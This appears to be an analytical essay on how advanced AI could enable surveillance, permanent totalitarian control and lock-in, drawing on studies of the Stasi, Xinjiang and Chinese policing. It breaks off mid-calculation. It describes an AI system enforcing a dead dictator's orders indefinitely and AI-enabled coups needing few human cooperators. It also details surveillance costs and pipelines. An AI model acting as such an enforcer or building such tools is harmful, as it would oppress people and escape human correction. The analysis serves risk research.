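# Surveillance and Permanent Total Control with Advanced AI: The Long-Run Risk to Human Freedom

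## What is meant by surveillance, total control and lock-in

Permanent total control means that a government, a small group or an AI system can watch and direct every person and can never be removed from power. This has never happened, but some writers on long-run risk take the possibility seriously because advanced AI may weaken the forces that brought down earlier tyrannies.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), a problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a concrete scenario. A dictator whose state has much better AI than its rivals uses the advantage to subdue them. He then puts one AI system in charge of the army, the surveillance network and the state's cyberweapons, with orders to keep society as he has arranged it. Many copies of the system exist, and error-correcting software keeps its goals from drifting. After the dictator dies, the system continues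 to find and stop anyone who begins to organise against it, and people born two thousand years later still live under his orders.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known picture of such a world is George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), in which the ruling party watches people through screens in their homes and intends to rule for ever. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought the idea into the study of catastrophe by listing a "repressive totalitarian global regime" among the ways humanity could lose its future. The economist Bryan Caplan asked in draft extracts on the website Econlib (2005) whether the short life of totalitarian regimes was inherent or accidental, and *The totalitarian threat* (2008) treated the idea as a problem of political history. *The precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, described a wider category, "unrecoverable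 dystopia", which includes permanent tyranny. In 2024, 80,000 Hours asked what people could do about the danger and ranked it somewhat below its most pressing problems. The literature is still small, and the organisation knew of nobody who worked on stable totalitarianism full time.

Bostrom's 2002 list has two relevant entries. In one, a religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, uses surveillance or mind control to protect its government from revolt, and halts technological progress. His model is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. In the other, a small group controls the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), chooses its goals, and so imposes the group's narrow values on everybody. Bostrom counts both as catastrophes because humanity would lose a good future, whether or not the people living under the regime were miserable.

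### Surveillance and control

Surveillance is the systematic collection and analysis of information about people in order to influence or manage them. Both a health service tracking an epidemic and a secret police force practice it. Total control is a condition in which a ruler can detect and prevent any action, and in the extreme case any thought, that threatens its rule. Surveillance provides only the means of detection. A state could film every street and still lack the police or loyal soldiers to act on what it saw.

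Surveillance and control are easy to confuse because watching people can change their behaviour by itself. The telescreen in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* picks up any sound above a very low whisper and the image of whoever stands in front of it, but the hero cannot know whether anybody is watching at a given moment. He has to behave as though somebody always is, which reduces the need for police.

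Total control also requires less than its name suggests. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) suggests that an institution that already dominated the world militarily and economically could plausibly stay in place with just enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle space. People under such an institution might trade, marry and worship as they pleased. "Total" describes how secure the ruler is, not how far the ruler reaches into ordinary life, for which political scientists have a separate pair of terms.

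### Authoritarian and totalitarian rule

An authoritarian regime mainly forbids opposition, whereas a totalitarian regime demands active submission in every part of life. The political scientist Juan Linz stressed this distinction because most undemocratic governments looked more like Franco's Spain than Hitler's Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union, as political scientist James Loxton explains in Persuasion's *James Loxton on Democracies and Dictators*.

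The distinction matters for guessing how a perfectly secure ruler would behave. According to the abstract of *The totalitarian threat*, brutal governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to retain power. Caplan thinks its main purpose was to remake ordinary, self-interested people as willing servants. If he is right, a totalitarian ruler whom technology had made secure would not necessarily become less brutal, though an authoritarian ruler who only wanted to stay in office might well do so. How bad a permanent regime would be therefore depends a great deal on what its rulers want from their subjects.

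### Long-lasting, permanent and locked in

Stable totalitarianism is totalitarian rule that lasts for many centuries or indefinitely. Writers use different minimum durations. Caplan uses a thousand years, while the 80,000 Hours profile refers in one place to centuries or millennia and in another to many millennia or perpetuity. All of these are far longer than any totalitarian regime on record has lasted. Duration also affects how a regime is classified. Bostrom lists a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade as an "endurable" risk, meaning that humanity could eventually recover, not that the regime would be tolerable.

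Lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the future is very unlikely ever to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden et al.) similarly counts a feature as locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run form before then and much less afterwards. Ord defines lock-in as key aspects of the future becoming almost impossible to change. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids "impossible" because one would have to specify for whom the change is impossible. An AI system built to dislike a certain change might be able to make it but never do so. The definition from Stafforini and Vandermerwe (2023), which appears in the survey *What is lock-in?*, requires only that a property be very likely to hold for a very long time, so it would also cover things that were never in doubt.

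Under these definitions, lock-in can be good or bad. Human extinction would be a lock-in event, and so would a guarantee of basic human rights that actually held permanently. Lock-in can also happen in stages. A regime that could secure its rule for a few decades might use that time to secure it for a few centuries, and so on.

### One country or the whole world

A tyranny can be permanent without being global. The dystopia entry in the wiki of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists North Korea as arguably a stable local dystopia. The 80,000 Hours profile includes a scenario in which a large country never becomes free while the rest of the world goes on.

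The global case is called a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, whether a state, an alliance or an AI. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says that a singleton could be a democratic world republic and contain great variety. He would not count even a government of the whole Earth as a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. He worries about a bad singleton because, with no other societies outside it, it would lack the pressures that can correct a bad state. Rivals can overtake or invade a badly run country, its people can emigrate, foreign technology can leak in, and the example of happier societies can inspire reform.

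A global and permanent regime could count as an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential for a good future. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts a risk as existential only if it would crush or prevent the lives of all or almost all future generations. When people survive such a catastrophe but are left in a terrible state they cannot escape, the result is called an unrecoverable dystopia. Ord describes this as "civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". In an interview with Andy Fitch, he gave the example of "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime has risen to global power.

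An unrecoverable dystopia doesn't need a ruler. Ord divides dystopias into those that some people want and enforce on others, those that most people want, and those that nobody wants. Total control by a regime is the first kind. The EA Forum entry illustrates the last kind with a toy example from the blogger Scott Alexander: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the arrangement, but it lasts because no one can safely be the first to stop.

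### Two meanings of "AI governance"

The phrase "AI governance" usually means the rules that societies make for AI, such as laws, technical standards, treaties and inspections. It can also mean governing with AI or being governed by it. Officials might use AI to decide whom to police, or an AI system might itself hold the powers of the state, like the dead dictator's machine.

A dictator's AI could clearly produce pervasive monitoring, and so could the rules made for AI. The rules are the more awkward case, because 80,000 Hours recommends work on them as a remedy for stable totalitarianism. It envisions shared international institutions that monitor where advanced AI is being developed and for what purpose, and technology for shutting systems down remotely. It also concedes that this vision gives rise to worries about an oppressive world government. Caplan fears that governments frightened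 of some global catastrophe will adopt widespread surveillance, and that a totalitarian movement will then take it over.

How intrusive the rules would be depends on what inspectors have to look at. Inspecting a few very large data centres would intrude little on anybody's private life. If dangerous systems could run on ordinary computers, inspectors would need to see into homes and offices.

### Three freedoms, and a ruler who only watches

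Philosophers disagree about what freedom is, and the view one holds affects how much one thinks a system of control takes away. Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) describes negative liberty, or freedom as non-interference, as the area within which a person can act without obstruction by others. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argues that non-interference is not enough. A slave with a kindly master may go for years without interference, yet he needs his master's permission for everything he does. Pettit calls this domination, which he defines as being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the other uses it. Freedom of thought is the freedom to form, hold and change one's beliefs without having to reveal them, and without anyone punishing or altering them.

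A ruler who watches everyone all the time and has the means to stop anyone has total control by the definition above, even if the ruler never intervenes. Bostrom describes a similar case, a superintelligent singleton that is virtually undetectable in daily life and merely enforces certain background conditions, such as security.

On Berlin's account, whether these people have lost liberty depends on why the ruler holds back. If it would not interfere no matter what they did, their negative liberty is intact. If it has not interfered only because nobody has yet tried anything forbidden, they have lost some liberty, since Berlin counted a locked door as a loss even to someone who never tries to open it. The people inside this society could not tell which kind of ruler they had.

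On Pettit's account, everyone is dominated in both cases because nothing checks the ruler, not because they are being watched. If citizens had a court that could really overrule the ruler, the same cameras would no longer put them at the ruler's mercy. The cameras would still invade their privacy, but no one would be dominated, if the ruler had no power to act.

The effect of surveillance on freedom of thought depends on what it can observe and whether people know about it. Secret surveillance that observes only outward behaviour does not interfere with thought. Once people know they are being watched, they may avoid the books and conversations that would have changed their minds, even if the ruler has punished nobody. Surveillance that could read thoughts would by itself take away the privacy of belief.

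Someone who defines freedom as non-interference can fairly ask what people lose under a truly harmless ruler. Pettit answers that they lose their standing as free people, which will persuade those who already share his view of freedom. A plainer answer, which needs no theory of freedom, is that they have no remedy if the ruler or its successor stops being harmless. Under lock-in, they would have none for as long as the regime lasted.

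### Emergence, domination, entrenchment

According to 80,000 Hours, stable totalitarianism could ruin humanity's whole future only if a totalitarian regime emerged, dominated all or a substantial part of the world, and entrenched itself indefinitely.

Emergence is the least speculative of these, since totalitarian regimes have existed and still do. The research institute V-Dem classes about half of the world's countries as autocratic and a fifth as closed autocracies, where citizens elect neither party leaders nor legislators, though many of these are authoritarian rather than totalitarian. No single state has dominated the world. The Mongols came closest, with about a fifth of the world's land and 30% of its people, along with the British Empire, which held about a quarter of each. A future regime might get further by force, by threats, or by taking over a great power or a world government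 from inside. Entrenchment would then mean surviving every rival, every rebellion and the death of every leader, which no regime has done for much more than a century.

80,000 Hours roughly estimates the risk over about the next century at 0.3%, based on a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Caplan's figure, which the 80,000 Hours profile quotes, is 5% for a world totalitarian government that arises within a thousand years and lasts for at least another thousand. The two estimates cover different periods, so they don't contradict each other, and both 80,000 Hours and Caplan admit to a good deal of guesswork. Caplan's estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease and rises to 25% if it drops to one, so nearly all of his worry depends on domination. His estimate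 excludes a regime that entrenched itself in one large country, which could still control a substantial fraction of humanity permanently.

The evidence is weaker for total control than for surveillance, and weakest for lock-in. Researchers can study surveillance today in states that already use AI to watch their people, and historians can say what ended the totalitarian regimes of the last century. There are only arguments about whether a regime could last for ever, so it makes sense to begin with what people can observe.

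## How AI changes surveillance

To use information about people, a state has to collect it, identify the person it concerns, link it to other records on that person, interpret it, and act on it. Until recently, nearly all of this took human labour, which limited how many people a state could watch closely. AI removes much of that labour, but far more at some steps than at others.

### What the Stasi needed people for

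East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, is a good baseline because it took surveillance about as far as a state could with paper, tape and people. By 1988 it had some 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial informers, according to the BStU, the agency that opened the Stasi's files to the public after reunification. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informers for 1989, based on research by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs; historians had previously put it at 174,000. East Germany had 16 million inhabitants, so there was one Stasi staff member or informer for every 57 of them. A state of 100 million would need about 1.75 million people for the same coverage.

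Most of them collected information. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) describes the informers as ordinary citizens who kept their regular jobs and secretly passed on what they learned from friends, neighbours and colleagues. Stasi officers also inspected the mail, eavesdropped on critics of the regime and broke into their flats. All of this produced letters, tapes and reports that someone then had to read or listen to.

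The Stasi could not listen to everybody. Monitoring all 16 million East Germans by microphone for 16 waking hours a day would have required 32 million listeners working eight-hour shifts. The Stasi therefore had to decide whom to suspect before it knew much about them, and everyone else had some protection because it had no time for them. Most of what people said to each other was never recorded, although the BStU's claim of total surveillance is fair if it means that an informer might turn up in any office or choir.

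### What AI does to each step

Surveillance data became easy to collect before AI played much part. Phone networks log where each phone is, banks log payments, and cameras film the streets. The Stasi had to place an informer in a workplace, whereas a modern state can often demand the records from a company. At this step, AI mostly adds speech recognition, which turns sound into searchable text. It doesn't help when two people leave their phones at home and talk in a field, so a state still needs an informer to learn what they said.

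Face recognition software helps identify people by turning a picture of a face into a long list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It then compares the list from a street camera with those in a database and returns any that are close enough. Operators choose how close the lists must be, and a looser setting misses fewer people but produces more false matches. Larger databases also produce more false matches. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a single search through a national database of 100 million faces would return about a hundred wrong people. Police can reduce these errors by searching a short watchlist instead, or by ruling out everyone whose phone was in another city that day.

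Ruling people out in that way means linking records, and most linking needs no AI. If a bank account, a train ticket and a phone contract all carry the same identity number, an ordinary database can join them at once, while a clerk with index cards might have taken days. AI helps with records that the database can't match, such as misspelt names, handwritten forms, or a face with no number attached. Linked records can also reveal what no single record contains. Suppose two men never phone each other, but their phones go offline in the same street for the same two hours every Thursday. Somebody would notice this only by putting their records together.

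Interpretation was the hardest step to automate until language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, became good at it. The older method was to search for keywords. The US Department of Homeland Security has a list of terms for monitoring social media, which the legal scholar Jonathon Penney reused for a study of Wikipedia, *Chilling Effects* (2016). Under "terrorism" the list has "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", but also "plot" and "target", which have everyday uses, as in a garden plot or a sales target. A keyword search also misses conspirators who use a code word for the bomb. A language model can take a whole conversation into account, in many languages, and an official can tell it in an ordinary sentence what to look for, such as everyone who has begun to complain about the governor since a factory closed.

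Processing speech with AI is also cheap. If each person speaks 16,000 words a day, that is about 21,000 tokens, the word fragments developers charge by. At ten US cents per million tokens, roughly what developers charged for their smallest models in 2025, processing everything one person said in a year would cost about 80 cents. For 100 million people, it would cost about 80 million dollars. Human listeners would need 200 million full-time workers to do the same job. Microphones, speech recognition and storage would add a great deal to the cost, and a small model would make many mistakes. Even so, a state would no longer have to choose suspects before it started listening.

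Acting on what surveillance finds still takes police and prison guards, unless machines take over that work too. There is some evidence of how AI changes police work. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local police in China hired significantly fewer officers in the year after buying face-recognition AI, and that a larger share of new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. The software seems to have replaced some of the watching while creating work for people who could read its output.

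### Searching old recordings

Inexpensive storage and AI analysis let a state investigate what people did before it suspected them. The Stasi could open a file on a man once it suspected him, but it could not find out what he had said at dinner three years earlier unless an informer had been there. A state that has kept everyone's messages, movements and street footage can come close to doing this, and it does not need to know in advance what it will look for.

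Suppose a teachers' association is legal this year and a new government bans it in five years. Officials could then ask for the names of everyone who went to its meetings, wrote warmly about it, or shared a car with its chairman. They could also run new software on old footage to identify faces too blurred for today's programs.

Paper made this sort of search slow. The BStU warned people who asked to see their own Stasi files that they might wait up to two years, because there were many requests and each took work, including blacking out other people's names. Paper files also had to stay where they were, and Stasi officers destroyed large amounts of them as the regime collapsed, before citizens' committees secured the rest. Officials can delete a digital archive quickly too, but they can also copy it, and a mild government can pass it on to a harsh one.

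A permanent record makes it harder for people to be careful. Besides considering what the present government dislikes, as people had to under the Stasi, they have to guess what every later government will dislike.

### Ten thousand plotters among a hundred million people

A ruler who fears a coup wants to know what people are planning as well as what they have done, and here the statistics are against him. Take a country of 100 million people, of whom 10,000 are plotting against the government. The police have a test that is right 99% of the time, meaning that it flags 99% of plotters and clears 99% of everybody else. It finds 9,900 plotters and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 99,990,000 innocent people, which is 999,900 of them. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is therefore

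$$\frac{9{,}900}{9{,}900 + 999{,}900} \approx 0.98\%.$$

Even a test that identified plotters with 99% accuracy would flag far more innocent people than plotters, because plotters are such a small share of the population. A real test would probably be less accurate, since developers would have to train it on the few past plots, and plotters try to look like everybody else.

This sum is a fair objection to the idea that a machine could simply pick out the disloyal. It is weaker as an argument that mass surveillance cannot work, because a flag need not lead to an arrest. Cheap AI can screen the flagged million again with a different test, and then again. If every test is right 99% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the others, the false alarms disappear quickly:

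| Tests passed through | Plotters still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9,900 | 999,900 | 1% |
| Two | 9,801 | 9,999 | 49.5% |
| Three | 9,703 | 100 | 99% |

The second test helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first test's. The innocent people whom the first test flags include the journalist who interviews dissidents, the plotter's sister and the chemistry teacher who reads about explosives, and they will look suspicious on any test that draws on the same messages and movements. If the second test repeated every error of the first, it would clear none of the million. A useful second test needs a new kind of evidence, such as a search of the flat or an interrogation, and collecting that again requires human labour. Reliable lie detection, which 80,000 Hours lists among the technologies that could help a totalitarian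 regime, would also provide new evidence, and readings of brain activity might too.

A ruthless regime might skip further tests. A democratic police force that arrested a hundred innocent people for each plotter would lose in court, and the minister would probably have to resign. A dictator might accept a million wrongful detentions, 1% of the population, to catch 9,900 of 10,000 plotters. He could also do something milder than detaining everyone flagged, such as barring them from the army and from flying.

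But false alarms hurt even a dictator. He has to guard the people he wrongly imprisons and do without their work, and he gives their families a reason to resent him. If most of the people he punishes are innocent, obeying him no longer keeps people safe, which defeats much of the purpose of punishment.

The base-rate problem is far milder when the police only want to recognise somebody they are already looking for. London's Metropolitan Police uses live face-recognition cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. It reported ten false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, or about one in 300,000. This is the force's own figure, and it includes only the mistakes that officers noticed. Matching a face with a photograph is also much easier than finding plotters, which requires judging people's intentions.

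### Self-censorship

A regime does not have to catch every plotter if fear of being caught deters most people from plotting. In the 1780s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a circular prison with cells around the edge and an inspector's tower in the middle. Blinds would hide the inspector, so prisoners would have to assume that he was always watching. The French philosopher Michel Foucault used the design as a model of modern power in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). He argued that the prisoners come to police themselves, and that schools, factories and hospitals train people in much the same way.

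Bentham's prison relied on prisoners believing they were being watched even when they were not. One inspector can look into only a few cells at a time, so a prisoner who broke a rule would often get away with it, and might conclude that the tower was empty. If software checked every recording, people would find far fewer occasions when they could break a rule unnoticed.

Penney studied how people react when they learn of surveillance but have not been threatened. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, about the agency's collection of internet data. Penney totaled the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched the terrorism terms on the Homeland Security list, from January 2012 to August 2014. The average monthly total fell by about a fifth after the disclosures, from 2.78 million views to 2.25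 million.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead if the numbers were already rising or falling. Penney therefore also fitted a model that separates a sudden drop from a gradual trend:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{time} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{intervention} + \beta_3 \cdot \text{postslope} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the number of views in month $t$, $\beta_0$ is the level at the start, $\beta_1$ is the monthly trend before June 2013, $\beta_2$ is the sudden change at that point, $\beta_3$ is the change in trend afterwards, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the variation the model doesn't explain. The sudden change was a loss of 995,085 views, over 30%. But fighting between Israel and Hamas in November 2012 and July 2014 distorted these results by sending huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%, and the trend changed from a gain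 of 41,421 views a month to a loss of 26,092.

Fear does not explain all of this drop, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% in the same month. Views of the terrorism articles fell by about ten percentage points more than that. Penney found no statistically significant drop in views of articles on domestic security agencies, or on infrastructure such as bridges and ports, which supports his explanation. His evidence for a lasting effect is weaker, since the change in the later trend was not statistically significant when he included the Hamas article. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, making the fall look steeper. Still, many people seem to have stopped reading these articles, even though reading them was legal.

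East Germans had more to fear, and Lichter and colleagues looked for effects on them long after the Stasi had gone. A simple comparison of places could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented or poor. East Germany's central government took almost all decisions, but the Stasi's district offices decided how heavily to spy on their own territory. Neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could therefore be much alike but have very different numbers of informers. Lichter and colleagues compared such counties, and used the average density of informers in the rest of each district to isolate the part of the difference that came from the district office's policy.

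Lichter and colleagues estimated the effect of raising spying density by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. That increase, more than a third of the average density, lowered people's trust in strangers after reunification by 0.1 standard deviations. It also reduced monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People in the more heavily watched counties were less interested in politics and less inclined to vote. These figures come from the working paper; the article published in an economics journal in 2021 has the same main result.

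The effect on trust is small, at 0.1 standard deviations, but strikingly, it outlived the state that caused it. It may not carry over to AI surveillance. The informers were people's friends and colleagues, and East Germans who found this out had good reason to trust each other less. If a state replaced its informers with software, it would not need people to betray their friends. Neighbours might then trust each other more than East Germans did, although they would have fewer unmonitored places to act on that trust.

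Fear also makes it harder for a ruler to learn what the public thinks, because people who hide their opinions from the police also hide them from the officials who are supposed to report them. A ruler who watches in secret learns more but deters less than one who lets people know they are being watched.

### Xinjiang and the Chinese police

The best-known case of computerised repression is Xinjiang, in western China, where the government detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims from 2017 onwards, by many outside estimates. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that connected the region's police to a central system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined records from checkpoints, phones, vehicles and other sources. The platform sent officers to investigate people for such things as using too much electricity,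 avoiding the front door or not mixing with neighbours.

Much of the logic that Human Rights Watch found in the app was simple. For example, it flagged people driving cars that belonged to someone else, so that officers would investigate. The system also required a great deal of labour, because officers typed in details by hand, including people's height and blood type. Xinjiang in those years is therefore better evidence about linked records and large numbers of police than about sophisticated AI. It also supports the point about ruthless regimes, because such loose rules were bound to produce enormous numbers of false alarms, and the government kept using them.

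Beraja and colleagues tried to measure how much difference AI made across China by matching reports of local unrest with records of what the police bought. ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control* reports that the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Where unrest was one standard deviation higher in one quarter, the police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more face-recognition AI in the next. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

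Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the purchases worked. Simply comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading, because police buy the most where they expect trouble. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, local weather such as thunder and rain helps predict whether a particular place will have one too. The study found that protest-prone weather led to less unrest where police had already built up more AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in face-recognition AI cut the weather's effect by a quarter, and the same increase in AI and cameras together cut it by about half.

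Cameras alone made no difference, nor did AI that other government departments had bought. This fits the idea that police already had more footage than they could watch, so they gained little from collecting more without a better way to identify people and interpret what was recorded.

The result is credible but not very precise. In two of the four versions of the main test, the effect of AI alone is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The data on unrest come from news reports, which can be censored, though Beraja and colleagues respond that the pattern is similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. A comparison between places also cannot rule out that some unrest moved to towns with less equipment. The main analysis excludes purchases by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so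 it may be least informative about the region where repression was harshest.

Beraja and colleagues measured whether unrest was less likely in a given quarter, over a few years ending in 2020. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Repression can work better for some years without giving a government permanent control. According to the BStU, the Stasi grew every year, but protesters stormed its headquarters in January 1990.

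In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues also followed firms that won a first police contract in a place with above-average unrest. Two years later, these firms were producing about 49% more software, including commercial software, and had become three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression thus funded better technology, which made repression more effective. The economists suggest that this cycle could keep an autocratic regime in power and its AI industry innovative. However, they inferred the political motive from the timing of the contracts and observed the cycle only in its early years.

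### Uses in 2025

These studies were done too early to cover language models, and most of what is publicly known about the models' use in surveillance comes from developers and journalists. In February 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported that it had banned the accounts of users, probably in China, who were working on a tool to scan Western social media for posts about Chinese politics. They had asked ChatGPT to help debug the code and write sales material. In October 2025 the company described another user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal to combine travel bookings with police records and warn of Uyghurs' movements.

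These reports show what tools some officials and contractors want. OpenAI could see only what people typed into its own product and could not establish whether anyone later used the tools. Its reports may also understate the problem, because no developer can see what a state does with a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

Elsewhere, states combined new methods with old ones. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iran was enforcing its headscarf law with drones, face recognition at the gate of a Tehran university, and a phone app that let approved citizens report women in cars. The app still depends on informers, as the Stasi did, but it gets their reports to the police much faster.

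Elected governments have used the same tools against political gatherings. In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament passed a law that let the police ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify and fine participants. The Budapest march that June drew well over 100,000 people, by most estimates its largest turnout ever, so fining even one marcher in ten would have meant more than 10,000 cases. The police later said they would take no action against participants, but they investigated the city's mayor for helping to organise the march.

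## Why totalitarian regimes have ended, and what AI could change

Surveillance alone has never kept a totalitarian regime in power; East Germany fell despite the Stasi. 80,000 Hours attributes the end of such regimes to some combination of defeat from outside, resistance from within, and failed succession, in which a leader dies or steps down and the next one cannot or will not carry on as before. For AI to make such a regime last, it would have to weaken all three.

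### How three regimes ended

Cambodia's Khmer Rouge fell to a foreign army. The Khmer Rouge took the capital, Phnom Penh, in April 1975 and murdered about a quarter of the population in under four years. They also raided villages across the border in Vietnam, which invaded on 25 December 1978 and captured Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979. Vietnam was itself a communist one-party state, so a country does not have to be free to overthrow a tyranny next door. Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and imperial Japan also lost to foreign armies after attacking other countries. A ruler who avoids such wars runs less risk of invasion, and one with nuclear weapons runs less still, as nobody has ever conquered a nuclear-armed totalitarian state.

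Romania's communist regime fell in December 1989 after the army changed sides. Protests against the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, began in Timișoara on 16 December, and soldiers shot at the crowds the next day. The protests spread to Bucharest. On 22 December, after the defence minister died of a gunshot wound, the army joined the protesters. Ceaușescu fled by helicopter that day, and a firing squad shot him on 25 December. His secret police had spied on Romanians for decades, but their surveillance was little use to him once soldiers would no longer shoot protesters.

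One officer's refusal to suppress protests makes little difference if the ruler can find another officer to do it. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese armies near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. Other officers took his men into the city, the army crushed the protests on the night of 3 June, and a court martial sent Xu to prison.

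The Soviet Union is the main example of failed succession. Stalin died in March 1953. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace him, denounced his crimes in a speech to the Communist Party in February 1956, and the state killed far fewer people from then on. Mikhail Gorbachev took over in March 1985, loosened censorship, allowed contested elections and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. By the end of December 1991 the Soviet Union had dissolved without a foreign invasion.

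### Caplan's argument about succession

Caplan's draft extracts on Econlib contain a dilemma that he thinks explains why totalitarian regimes have not lasted. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Every ruler dies, so a regime can outlast its founder only if his successors are as committed as he was.
2. A totalitarian state with freer rivals has to keep up with them in weapons and industry, or it will fall dangerously behind.
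3. To keep up, the people who may one day run the state have to learn about the rivals, for example by travelling and reading foreign books.
4. They find out that people in freer countries live better, and some of them lose faith in their own system.
5. Sooner or later one of these people takes power and relaxes the terror.

A ruler can therefore either isolate his possible successors and let the country fall behind, or educate them and risk their loyalty. He would not face this choice in a world without freer states, because his successors would have nothing better to discover. A single world government would create such a world. An older version of the 80,000 Hours profile, summarising Caplan, notes that several governments would have the same effect if all of them were totalitarian. These governments would still compete, but contact between them would not weaken anyone's loyalty.

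This is why Caplan names two dangers: any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession, and political movement towards world government. Dictators have long wanted such technology. According to 80,000 Hours, Kim Il-sung, the founder of North Korea, spent public money on longevity research and received blood transfusions from young Koreans before he died in 1994, aged 82.

Caplan argued on Econlib (2010) that the Soviet Union fell because the half-hearted communists who had taken over, like Gorbachev, "just weren't evil enough to retain power". He thinks Stalin would have murdered a few million people, starting with active dissidents, and stayed in power. Caplan also thinks luck played a large part. In a later exchange with readers on Econlib, he said the party had already passed Gorbachev over for older men who soon died. If they had lived a few years longer, a younger hard-liner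 might have got the post, and reform could have taken decades more.

Some evidence supports the fourth step. Boris Yeltsin, who became Russia's first president, visited a Texas supermarket in 1989 and later wrote that the full shelves had made him despair for the Soviet people. But Caplan himself treats the step as less important than his dilemma requires. When a reader suggested that knowledge of the West had eroded the regime's confidence, he replied that this was a minor factor compared with Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin and the return of former prisoners to the party. If so, getting rid of freer states would solve only part of a totalitarian regime's problem, because successors can also lose faith over what the regime itself has done.

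North Korea is a harder case for the argument. Power there passed from father to son in 1994 and to the grandson, Kim Jong Un, in 2011, with a much richer South Korea next door. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, but the contrast with North Korea does not seem to have softened him. A commenter on Econlib argued that a dictator gets rid of everyone almost as ruthless as he is, so his successor is bound to be milder unless he has raised his own heir. This explanation does not depend on foreign influence. The same commenter doubted that North Korea would have lasted so long without China's support.

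Other accounts of the Soviet collapse put less weight on Gorbachev's character. The historian Chris Miller argues that Gorbachev understood China's market reforms and tried to copy them, but that agricultural and industrial lobbies blocked him and the state went bankrupt. The economist Sergei Guriev, who summarizes this argument in a review of Miller's book, broadly agrees. According to a review by the economist Vladimir Popov, experts in China generally hold Gorbachev directly responsible but also blame the Soviet system. They say it failed to stimulate people's enthusiasm and creativity, and that growth slowed.

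Hard-liners did try to take over in August 1991, when they detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because the commanders of an elite KGB unit would not storm the parliament building. Caplan could answer that these plotters were half-hearted too, but even a leader as ruthless as Stalin would have needed people to do the killing.

There have been too few totalitarian regimes to settle which account is right. But in every account the rulers depended on other people, whether heirs to keep believing, managers to change how they worked, or soldiers to shoot. AI matters to the argument mainly because it might end that dependence.

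### Ruling without soldiers and officials

The philosopher David Hume observed in 1741 that the governed are always stronger than their government. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards like men, by winning their opinion. Totalitarian rule needs a great many guards. As Caplan says in *The totalitarian threat*, the main way to make threats of harsh punishment credible is to carry them out on a massive scale, and until now people have had to carry them out.

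In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI developer Anthropic, argues that today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often have a limit to how cruel they will be. He fears that AI could make these people unnecessary, and that machines would have no such limit. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could use an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

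Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, apply the same reasoning to the seizure of power. Plotters today need some soldiers and officials to act with them and many others to stand aside. Any one of these people might refuse or warn somebody. Suppose a plot needs 50 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that all 50 go along is

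$$0.95^{50} \approx 8\%.$$
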